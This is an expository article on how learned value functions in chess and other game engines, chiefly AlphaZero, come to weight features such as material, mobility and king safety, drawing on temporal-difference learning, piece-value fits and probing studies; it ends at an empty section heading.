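# Learned value functions in game-playing agents: do features that predict winning become ends in themselves?

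## What is a learned value function, and how does a game program use it?

A value function takes a situation and returns a number that estimates how well things will turn out from there. In chess, the situation is a board position, and the number is the expected result on a scale from certain loss to certain win. A value function is learned if it comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable weights.

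Chess programs, or engines, need such estimates because no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) puts the number of chess positions at roughly $10^{47}$, so a machine spending one nanosecond on each would need about $10^{38}$ seconds. Almost every engine therefore combines a search, which explores possible moves and replies, with an evaluator, which scores a single position without looking further ahead (Pálsson and Björnsson, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, 2023).

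For decades people wrote the evaluator by hand, as a weighted sum:

$$h(s) = c_1 f_1(s) + c_2 f_2(s) + \ldots + c_n f_n(s)$$

Each $f$ measures one feature of the position $s$, such as how many pieces each side has left, and each $c$ is that feature's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this kind of sum to evaluate 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the sum with a network that learned entirely from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million. Leela Chess Zero,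 another leading engine, also relies on a learned network, and Stockfish has used one since version 12.

Extra pieces, room to move and a sheltered king all help a player win at chess, and learned evaluators respond to them, although the rules award nothing for them. Whether an engine that plans with such an evaluator comes to pursue these features for their own sake depends on where the evaluator's scores come from and how the engine uses them.

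### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical signal called the reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) use chess as an example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The natural rewards in chess are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, so capturing a queen earns nothing. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game". The reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

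Value is the total reward that an agent can expect from a given position onward. Since all the reward in chess arrives at the end, value comes down to the expected result. A value of +0.3 might mean 65% wins and 35% losses, or 30% wins and 70% draws. (So "chance of winning", the everyday phrase, is a little loose wherever draws are common.)

A policy gives each possible move a probability. A program can play chess without any values by making the policy's most probable move.

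In their opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are only predictions of reward and would not exist without it. But they also note that agents choose their actions on the basis of values. At move 20 of a chess game, the program has received no reward and may not receive any for another hour, so it has only predictions to guide it. If its prediction rises whenever it wins a rook, it will try to win rooks. Someone who watched only ordinary games could not easily tell whether the program's goal was to win rooks or to win the game.

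### How AlphaZero learns its values

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs both a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The input lists where the pieces stand in the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights and counters for repetitions and moves. It contains no piece count or safety score, so the network has to compute any such features from the input.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop. It starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, and before each move it runs a search of 800 simulated lines of play, then picks a move according to how often the search visited it. When the game is over, the rules of chess supply the outcome $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$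 to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference $(z - v)^2$ trains the value to match the final result. If the network gave +0.4, the penalty is 0.36 after a win and 1.96 after a loss. The logarithm term trains the policy to match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the proportions in which the search visited each move, and the remaining term discourages large weights. The new network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess this took 700,000 training steps, 44 million games and about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

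The single number that minimises squared error is the average of the outcomes. Suppose the network cannot tell a group of positions apart, and 50% of them led to wins, 30% to draws and 20% to losses. Its best output for all of them is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. The value therefore predicts the average result of games between copies of AlphaZero, which may differ from the result under perfect play.

The policy's part of the formula does not include the outcome $z$. Who won affects the policy only indirectly, through the values that guided the search that produced the visit counts. The policy and value outputs share most of a network but learn from different targets, so they may conflict on a given move.

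Even the recorded outcome of a game can depend on the network's own forecast. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a training run in which the program played only 20% of its games to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned once the network's value implied an expected score of 5% or less. Those resignations were labelled as losses based on the network's forecast, without a checkmate to confirm it. The forecast is probably right nearly every time, so this affects the training signal only slightly.

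### Two ways of looking ahead

A search begins at the current position and stops at positions called leaves, which the evaluator scores. Engines differ in how they use these scores to choose a move. *Learning to Play* has a small example in which the engine has three moves (here A, B and C) and the opponent has three replies to each. The book's code gives every leaf one score for its value and another for material. The comparisons in the table are simple arithmetic on those numbers.

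| Move | Values at the leaves | Lowest value | Plain average | Material at the same leaves | Lowest material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 7, 3, 4 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 4 | 3, 7, 1 | 1 |

Minimax, the principle behind most traditional engines, assumes that each side plays the move that is best for itself. The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value, so A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, and the engine plays B. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Once the engine has found that B guarantees 2 and that one reply limits C to at most 1, it skips the other replies to C because they cannot change the decision.

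AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which averages leaf scores. Each simulation walks down the tree and at every step favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value for the side to move. At the leaf it collects a score and updates the averages along its path. Strong replies get more and more of the visits, so with enough simulations the average for C sinks towards 1. A plain average over all replies would favour C, because it would give the opponent's blunders as much weight as strong replies. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits once the search ends.

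With either method, a terminal position (one in which the game is over) gets its true result, and every other leaf gets an estimate. Checkmate is a win, however few pieces the winner has left. A feature like material can therefore affect the choice of move only where the search has not reached the end of the game, which is nearly everywhere in the opening and middlegame. Some engines also carry tables of solved endgames, which give the right move in positions with up to six or seven pieces, but AlphaZero used none.

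The material columns show how much the choice of move depends on those estimates. A minimax search over the material scores picks A, which guarantees a score of 3. If the values in the left-hand columns are the true ones, A is worth only 1 and B is the better move. The search worked correctly, but the material scores it was given at the leaves measured the wrong thing.

### Material, mobility and king safety

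Each side in chess starts with sixteen pieces of unequal strength, and a player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no move can save it. Almost every other feature of the game that players discuss matters because it helps them give checkmate or avoid it. Three of these features come up throughout the research on chess engines, and Pálsson and Björnsson explain how Stockfish's old hand-written evaluator measured them.

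Material is the total worth of a side's pieces. On the traditional scale, a pawn counts as one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A side with more pieces can attack with more of them than the opponent can hold off, and an extra pawn may reach the far side of the board and become a queen. But a player who is a queen ahead still loses if they are checkmated on the next move.

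Mobility is how freely the pieces can move. Stockfish approximated it by counting the safe squares each piece could move to. Mobility helps because mobile pieces can reach an attack or a defence in time. But it doesn't help win the game when there is nothing worth attacking, and a side with cramped pieces can still win if it has a checkmate available.

King safety measures how exposed a player's king is to attack. It is the feature most closely tied to the rules, since checkmate decides the game, but a perfectly sheltered king only delays defeat if the rest of the position is collapsing. King safety also matters less once most of the pieces are gone. Good players then move the king into the open, where it is more useful and few pieces remain that could trap it.

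### Reading features with probes

Anyone can look up the weight on mobility in a hand-written evaluator, but a neural network has no single weight for it. Researchers instead train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a feature from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way from board to score.

AlphaZero's network consists mainly of 20 successive blocks, each outputting 16,384 activations. To probe a block for mobility, McGrath and colleagues calculated Stockfish's mobility score for positions from human games. They then fitted a weighted sum of the block's activations to that score on 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and tested the fit on 30,000 other positions. Good predictions mean that the block carries information about mobility in an easily readable form. They ran the same procedure on the raw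 board input, to see how much the network's own processing added, and on random numbers, to check that the probe could not predict mobility from meaningless input.

A probe detects correlation, but McGrath and colleagues note that it cannot establish causation. A network might compute mobility without using it to calculate the value.

### A test for means and ends

A feature that raises the value may still be only evidence of a coming win, as dark clouds are evidence of rain. One possible test of whether an agent treats the feature as an end is to look at its choices in positions where the feature no longer raises its chance of winning. The agent treats the feature as an end to the extent that it keeps choosing it in those positions.

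Evidence that AlphaZero values material for its own sake comes in degrees. Its reward has no bonus for speed, so if two moves both win for certain, capturing a spare rook on the way doesn't lower the reward, and one such capture is very weak evidence. A steady habit of capturing rooks in those positions would be stronger evidence, and captures that turned wins into draws would be stronger still. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage in several games of the 2018 match, so it does not always put keeping material first. It could still overvalue material in other positions.

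A program can keep choosing a useless feature for two quite different reasons. One is a mistaken estimate. Suppose a program playing White can either capture an undefended queen or make a quiet defensive move. Its value function assigns +0.9 to the position after the capture, because sides with an extra queen nearly always won in training, and +0.2 to the position after the defensive move. The program takes the queen, and Black forces checkmate in a sequence longer than the search covered. The program chose the capture because it predicted a win, and it would have defended if it had evaluated both positions correctly.

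The other is a preference that goes against the agent's own estimate. Here the value function gives +0.95 to a quiet move that traps the enemy king and +0.6 to the capture of a rook, but the program captures the rook anyway. Bad forecasting cannot explain that choice, and better forecasts would not correct it, because the program's forecast was already higher for the quiet move.

An engine that always plays the move with the highest score after search cannot go against that score. AlphaZero can sometimes play a lower-valued move, because it chooses the most visited move, and the visits depend on the policy as well as on the values. The values constrain the choice least when a program plays directly from its policy without search. If a search finds a refutation and overturns the evaluator's first score for a move, a program that avoids the move is still following its estimate, as revised by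 the search.

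## How does a feature that predicts winning get into the value function?

A chess network has to learn the value of an extra knight from the results of games, because the rules give no reward for the knight and a network with random weights has no consistent preference for one. Training passes credit for those results back to the knight.

### Passing credit back from the result

Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate by means of the estimate that follows it in the game. When play goes from position $s$ to position $s'$, the update is

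$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of $V(s')$.

Suppose a program wins three games in the same way. It plays a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once so that the opponent can save only one. The fork lets it capture a knight, and it wins the game because of the extra knight. All values start at 0, a win counts as 1, and the step size is 0.5.

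| Won games so far | Value of the fork | Value of the extra knight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first game, the fork leads to a position worth 0, so the fork's value stays at 0. The extra knight leads to a win, so its value rises halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. In the second game, the fork leads to that position, now worth 0.5, so the fork's value rises halfway, to 0.25. The program has received a reward only for winning, not for the fork or the extra knight. With more wins, both values approach 1. If it sometimes lost with the extra knight, they would hover around the program's average result instead.

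AlphaZero fits every position's value directly to the final result instead of to the next prediction. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes the two methods as the ends of one scale, set by a number called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ each prediction moves towards the next prediction, and at $\lambda = 1$ towards the final result. With $\lambda = 1$, the same three games would raise the fork's value to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, matching the knight's. Both methods end up estimating the expected result after the fork.

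Step-by-step updates and fitting final results can still disagree if the value function groups different positions together. Suppose sides a knight ahead win 80% of their games, but only 60% when they won the knight through a fork that exposed their own king. Suppose also that the function has a single estimate for "a knight ahead". Step-by-step updates with $\lambda = 0$ give this fork 80%, because they copy the estimate for the next position. Fitting final results gives it 60%, the correct figure. Step-by-step updates can therefore give a move too much credit for gaining a useful means, because the credit doesn't depend on how the player gained it.

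### The first learned piece values

People set the numbers in the earliest evaluation functions. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used the traditional piece values and added 0.1 for each extra legal move. He gave the king an artificial value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else. Shannon described the principles behind these numbers as generalisations from many games, with only "a kind of statistical validity", and he thought particular positions could probably contradict almost any of them.

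In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a program that adjusted many of its own weights. He thought of the terms with small weights as intermediate goals on the way to those with larger weights. If the program could not look far enough ahead to leave the opponent without a move, it played for a lead in pieces, and if that was also too far ahead, it played for a better position. But Samuel fixed the sign of the piece term himself. With the sign reversed, the program played "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. He in effect called the sign one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. Having more pieces was therefore partly an end that Samuel built in, whereas AlphaZero has to learn from results whether pieces are good to have.

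Beal and Smith (1997) tested whether temporal-difference learning could find the values of chess pieces by itself. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 1999) gives the fullest account. The program's evaluator counted only material, and all five types of piece, from pawn to queen, started with a weight of 1. The program searched four half-moves ahead (two moves by each side), then searched captures, and chose at random between moves with equal scores. It played five runs of 10,000 games against itself, adjusting the weights after each game. With a pawn scaled to 1, knights ended up between 2.6 and 3.0, bishops between 3.1 and 3.6, rooks between 4.6 and 5.3, and queens between 11.0 and 12.8. In matches of 2,000 games against the same program with the traditional values, each of the five learned sets scored 58% or 59%.

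The learned piece values depended partly on how the players chose their moves. The queen's learned value averaged 8.1 pawns with a search of three half-moves and 11.5 with a search of four. Smith attributes such swings between odd and even depths to a bias in the search for or against the side to move. When both sides played random moves, the program learned nothing useful from 10,000 games. Learning was also slow and erratic with very shallow searches. Smith's explanation is that the side that got ahead played too badly to turn its advantage into wins, which would make extra material a poor predictor of victory.

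Baxter and his colleagues faced a related problem because their program KnightCap learned by playing people and other programs on the internet. A trap that works only against careless opponents will also predict winning if the opponents are careless enough. To avoid learning to predict its opponents' blunders, KnightCap ignored any rise in its evaluation that followed a reply it had not predicted. It started with standard values for the pieces and zero for every other feature. Within 308 games its rating rose from 1650, an average club player's level, to 2150, which Baxter and colleagues compare to a human master. KnightCap learned weights for the other features as it improved, though the material weights, except the pawn's, could change too.

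### Fitting a weight to many results at once

A simple statistical fit, called logistic regression, shows what size a weight should end up at. It turns a weighted sum into a probability of winning. With one feature, the formula is

$$p(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wd}}$$

where $d$ is +1 for the side that is a piece ahead and −1 for the side that is a piece behind. Suppose there are no draws and the side ahead wins 80% of the games. A weight of 1 predicts 73%, which is too low, so training raises it. A weight of 2 predicts 88%, so training lowers it. The weight settles where the prediction is right:

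$$w = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

This weight measures how well the feature separates winners from losers, which may have little to do with how important the feature is. *Finding the value of pieces*, a post on the chess site Lichess, fitted this kind of formula to 100,000 positions from games between engines. The queen came out at 9.82 pawns and the king at 0. Losing the king loses the game, but both sides always have exactly one, so counting kings cannot help to predict who wins. (Shannon's 200 was an instruction about checkmate, so the two numbers don't conflict.)

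Features seldom come one at a time, though. A side with an extra piece usually has more moves as well. Suppose that in every position one side is a piece ahead and one side is more mobile, and that in 80% of positions it is the same side. A side with both advantages wins 85% of the time. A side with the extra piece but less mobility wins 60%. The overall figure for the side a piece ahead is still 80%, but the weights depend on what the fit includes:

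| Features in the fit | Weight on material | Weight on mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Material only | 1.39 | – |
| Mobility only | – | 1.15 |
| Both | 1.07 | 0.66 |

If a programmer fitted the two features separately, each weight would include some of the credit that belongs to the other feature. Adding the two weights would then give a predicted win rate of 93% for a side with both advantages, which actually wins 85% of the time. Fitting the features jointly can divide the credit correctly because they favor different sides in a fifth of the positions. If they always favored the same side, any two weights with the right sum would fit the results equally well, and the division of credit would depend on details of the training such as the starting weights.

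When material is hidden from the learner, the mobility-only evaluator predicts a 76% chance of winning for the more mobile side, even when that side is a piece down and actually wins 40% of the time. A program using this evaluator would give up pieces for mobility because it overestimates its chance of winning, although it would look as though it valued mobility for its own sake. Hiding material can even give mobility a weight when mobility has no effect on winning. If the side a piece ahead won 80% of the time regardless of mobility, the joint fit would give mobility a weight of 0, but the mobility-only fit would still give it 0.75.

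How much this matters in a real program has to be tested. Smith warned that the best material values might change once an evaluator also scored position, but when he added weights for where the pieces stood, the material values came out similar. A neural network like AlphaZero's receives the whole board, but it still has to learn to compute features from it. Until it learns a particular feature, simpler features that tend to occur with that one can get its credit.

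### Features that nearly always help, and features that need conditions

A weight changes only when its feature appears in training. If one side is ahead on material in half of all positions, the learner gets 500 chances to correct the weight on material in a thousand positions, compared with 10 for a feature that appears once in a hundred. These corrections add up only if they mostly push the weight in the same direction, as they do when the feature nearly always helps. If it helps in some positions and hurts in others, they push the weight back and forth.

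Smith's runs fit this picture. The queen's weight quickly rose above the others, and the order of all the pieces was clear after a few hundred games. He repeated the experiment with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which pieces can promote to stronger ones. The weights on promoted pieces were much less reliable, and some games had no examples of a given promoted piece. A promoted silver and a promoted pawn move identically, but with a search of three half-moves the promoted silver's weight averaged 0.23 and the promoted pawn's 0.70. With a search of four, the averages were 0.77 and 0.71. Smith suggests that the two values could really differ, because a captured piece in shogi changes sides and loses its promotion, so losing a promoted silver gives the opponent a better piece than losing a promoted pawn. He also thinks some of these weights had not settled, and the size of the silver's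 jump makes that seem likely. AlphaZero, too, learned about material before most subtler concepts.

Mobility helps in many different positions because a player can benefit from having more moves to choose from without knowing which one will be needed ten moves later. Smith reports an odd result that he and Beal had found earlier: a program that searches deeply and scores the leaves with random numbers plays far better than one that picks random moves. This is probably because the search favours positions in which its own side has many moves and the opponent has few, even though the program has no weight on mobility. The best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, the best of 10 averages 0.91 and the best of 30 averages 0.97.

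Other features, such as an active king (one that has moved out into the open), help only under certain conditions, and a single weight cannot represent that. Suppose the side with the more active king wins 30% of games from middlegame positions and 70% from endgame positions, and three-quarters of the training positions are middlegames. A single weight fitted to all positions would be about −0.41, so the evaluator would penalize an active king even in endgames, where it helps. Fitting a separate weight for each phase gives −0.85 in the middlegame and +0.85 in the endgame.

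Programmers have attached such conditions by hand. KnightCap eventually had 1,468 features, each with separate weights for the opening, the middlegame, the endgame and the final attack on the king, or 5,872 weights in total. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which score combinations of features together, and he considered the tables much superior. A deep network can learn the conditions itself, but only from positions in which they matter. If an extra rook fails to win in one training position in ten thousand, learning what is special about that position barely reduces the training error, so the network will probably score it like any other position with an extra rook.

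### Piece values under other rules

If a weight on material reflects what helps to win, it should change when the rules do. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, provide the clearest test. They trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for standard chess and for each of nine variants, and had each one play 10,000 fast games against itself. They then predicted the results from piece counts alone:

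$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d)$$

Here $d$ lists the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, plus a constant. The tanh curve is the logistic curve stretched to run from −1 to +1. The fit minimises the squared difference from the final result, as AlphaZero's value training does. The table gives the piece values, in pawns, for standard chess and three of the variants. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance one or two squares from anywhere on the board, and in Pawn-sideways chess they can also step one square to the side.

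| Piece | Standard chess | No castling | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Bishop | 3.33 | 3.13 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| Rook | 5.63 | 5.02 | 3.58 | 2.99 |
| Queen | 9.5 | 9.49 | 7.12 | 5.92 |

Removing castling hardly changes how the pieces move, and their values barely change, except that the rook is worth somewhat less. Making the pawns more mobile lowers the value of every other piece relative to a pawn. A queen is still worth about the same number of knights (3.1 in standard chess, 3.2 in Torpedo and 3.3 in Pawn-sideways), so most of the drop comes from pawns being worth more, not from the knight and queen becoming weaker.

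These numbers come from game results, not from the network's weights. Tomašev and colleagues also caution against treating them as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games are less varied than human ones. But AlphaZero's play is consistent with them. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports that in Pawn-sideways chess AlphaZero often rated trading a knight or bishop for two pawns as favourable, which would normally be a bad trade under standard rules.

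Other programs and variants give similar evidence. The Lichess post applied its fit to crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, and the queen's value fell from 9.82 pawns to 3.94. Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) had programs learn piece values through self-play in crazyhouse and two other variants, and got values quite different from those of standard chess. Programs generally played better with the learned values than with the ones earlier programs used.

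The weight on a piece depends on the rules used in training, and it stays the same if the rules change afterward without further training. An evaluator with the standard values would count giving up a knight for two pawns as a loss of about one pawn. Under Pawn-sideways rules, the same trade gains about 0.2 pawns. A program that kept refusing the trade would be using a forecast learned in a different game, though it would appear to be attached to its knights. Training on enough games under the new rules should correct the forecast.

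## What does AlphaZero's chess network encode, and what drives its value estimate?

To find out whether AlphaZero's network takes an extra knight into account, researchers have to compare the network's activations and value output with features that people can measure on the board. Piece values fitted to game results do not show this. McGrath and colleagues made the comparison in a 2021 preprint and its 2022 journal version, and most later work on concepts in chess networks starts from their study.

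### What the probes could read

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saving checkpoints (copies of the network) during training. They fitted probes for chess features to every block of many checkpoints. Some features came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluator, including material, mobility, king safety and threats (attacks on enemy pieces). They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. All checkpoints were tested on the same positions, so a change in a probe's accuracy could only come from a change in the network.

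For features with a numerical score, they measured accuracy as

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the feature's score in a position, $\hat{c}$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. At 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of what guessing the average would give, so a typical error is about half as large.

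Early in training, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score for a position from AlphaZero's network. By 64,000 steps, they could predict it from the tenth block with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Some agreement is expected because both systems estimate which side is better, but AlphaZero reached it without human games or human-written features.

A probe could read the number of pieces each side had directly from the input, but the difference between the two counts became readable only after training, and more clearly in deeper blocks. Training had apparently led the network to compare the counts and store the result compactly. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy increased with depth throughout the network. So the network encodes some information about checkmate itself, at least one move ahead, as well as about material,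 which is a means to it.

In well-trained networks, other features, including threats and imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for each side's mix of pieces), were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information for further calculations and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

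The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score also had a pattern. The top 0.05% included 12 positions that the probe rated higher for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to a difference in search. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to account for the next capture. Stockfish searches further when captures are under way, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for them. If this is right, AlphaZero's estimate reflects some imminent captures as well as the material on the board.

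### Which features predict the value

Because probes cannot show whether the network uses a feature, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output $v$ from human features alone:

$$\hat{v}(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} c(s) + b)$$

Here $c(s)$ lists the features' scores in position $s$, $w$ lists their weights, and $b$ is a constant. Tomašev and colleagues used the same kind of formula for piece values under altered rules, but they fitted it to game results rather than to the network's estimate. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the average absolute error, because minimising squared error made the piece weights systematically too small.

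They began with piece counts, using only positions in which the two sides had different pieces. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights approached the textbook piece values. The fit to game results in standard chess had also produced similar values. On average, then, AlphaZero's network seems to value a piece at about what it contributes to winning. It could still overvalue pieces in particular kinds of position, since errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

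In another fit, the researchers used six of Stockfish's features together: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, to make the weights comparable. Suppose the weight on material were 0.8. A side one standard deviation ahead in material, and otherwise level, would get a value of $\tanh(0.8) = 0.66$. At two standard deviations it would get 0.92, and at three 0.98. Extra material adds less and less but always adds something, even when the game is already won. This follows from the researchers' formula. AlphaZero's own network is more flexible and could learn to assign no value to a useless rook.

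The preprint and the journal version date the features somewhat differently:

| Feature | Preprint, 2021 | Journal version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Counts from about 16,000 steps | Weight differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Count from about 32,000 steps | Weights differ from zero only past 8,000 steps and rise substantially from 32,000 |
| Space | Appears late, with a low weight | Weight differs from zero at 2,000 steps |
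| Imbalance | Small negative weight, negligible effect | Small weight at 32,000 steps, then about zero |

For the journal version, McGrath and colleagues used three training runs and tested when each weight became statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen well before the weight is large. In both versions, material gains weight before king safety, threats and mobility, as one would expect if the network learns soonest about features that nearly always help.

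Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared the checkpoints' play in 100 games from each of three pairings before seeing any of these measurements. In his view, the network at 16,000 steps assessed material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. It lost all 100 games to the network at 32,000 steps. The 32,000-step network misjudged king safety, underestimating the 64,000-step network's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimating its own attacks. It lost 79 games to the 64,000-step network and won one. The 128,000-step network predicted more accurately which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted the 64,000-step network's sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material.

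Kramnik's description is consistent with a mistaken value estimate. At 32,000 training steps, the network already counted material, but the weight on king safety had only begun to rise, and the network's errors were about whether attacks would work. As training on more results improved its forecasts, its play changed. But Kramnik's description is one expert's reading of the games, and it does not include the values the networks assigned to the moves they chose.

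The training runs also differed in ways that had little to do with winning. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One network's policy gave the first reply a probability of 92.8% and the second 2.0%, while a network from another run gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. Because the preference reverses from one run to another, it is more likely an accident of training than a sign of attachment to something one of the moves achieves.

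### What the regression leaves open

The fitted weights describe the network's output but don't show how the network computes it. One network might add up material while another counts the squares each side attacks. A side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so a regression on material could give both networks similar weights. The two networks would disagree only in unusual positions, such as one where a side has many pieces shut in behind its own pawns. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes have the same problem. A probe may detect a different feature that is correlated with the one it was trained on, and testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the two features are correlated there too.

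A low score is also hard to interpret. The penalty on a probe's weights forces it to use only a few activations. Suppose that when a queen can be captured, the network activates the place in the block that corresponds to the queen's square. The probe may then use only the activations for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest, even though the network encodes them all. For a feature like threats, Stockfish's formula also includes a judgement about how serious each threat is, so a probe may do badly because the network failed to compute the threats or because it computed them and weighted them differently.

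Threats became harder to decode from the network's activations in late blocks, yet they helped predict its value estimate. Both results can be true because the regression used threat scores from Stockfish's formula, not from the activations. The network could have included threats in its overall estimate without still representing them separately. A researcher who probed only the last block might wrongly conclude that threats did not matter.

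The usual way to separate cause from correlation is to change one thing and watch the effect, but chess features are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is pinned because it shields its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so no legal change to the board alters only the threat to the queen. Researchers can instead change the activations that seem to represent the threat. McGrath and colleagues point out that this tests whether the network uses those activations, but it could also put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

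### Testing use as well as representation

It is easier to test whether a program acts on a concept in the board game Hex than in chess. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Beginners learn a pattern called the bridge, in which filling either of two empty cells would connect two of a player's pieces. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. A program that uses bridges should therefore make that reply whenever the opponent intrudes and the connection matters, whereas greater mobility in chess seldom requires one particular move.

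Lovering and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), studied AlphaZero on a 9-by-9 Hex board with methods adapted from research on language models. They examined short-term and long-term concepts and asked whether a program succeeds for the right reasons, which its win rate cannot show. McGrath and colleagues note that the Hex study covered the use of concepts as well as their representation. Neither guarantees the other, so a probe might find the bridge in a network that fails to complete it, or a program might complete every bridge because its search finds the reply each time, even though its network has no readable bridge feature.

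### Concepts that people had not named

Probes can only find features that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without starting from human ones. They took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position and compared it with lines the search had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfied

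$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \geq v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and the rejected line. The score along $v$ must be at least as high in the preferred line at every step, and minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the direction simple. (To find things that AlphaZero was avoiding, they reversed the inequality.)

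Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker checkpoint. They trained the checkpoint on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then eliminated 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did. Four leading grandmasters studied examples of the surviving concepts. They found AlphaZero's preferred moves in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its solutions, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. With so few players and no comparison group, the improvement could partly reflect easier puzzles or a greater readiness to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

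One puzzle shows that AlphaZero does not simply assign each piece a fixed value. White puts a bishop on g5, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to play the bishop to e3 at once. But the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for only a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better after this sacrifice but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. A weighted sum of piece counts would score the sacrifice the same in both cases.

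Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero's plans in terms of means and ends. Maximising the result is the terminal goal, and winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board is an instrumental goal. They assume this, and their method could not refute it. If AlphaZero valued material for its own sake, its preferred lines would often contain more material than the rejected ones, and a direction that tracked material would satisfy the same inequality. The queen sacrifice is better evidence that material is instrumental, because AlphaZero gave up material where doing so improved its prospects.

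### Concepts in a chess program without search

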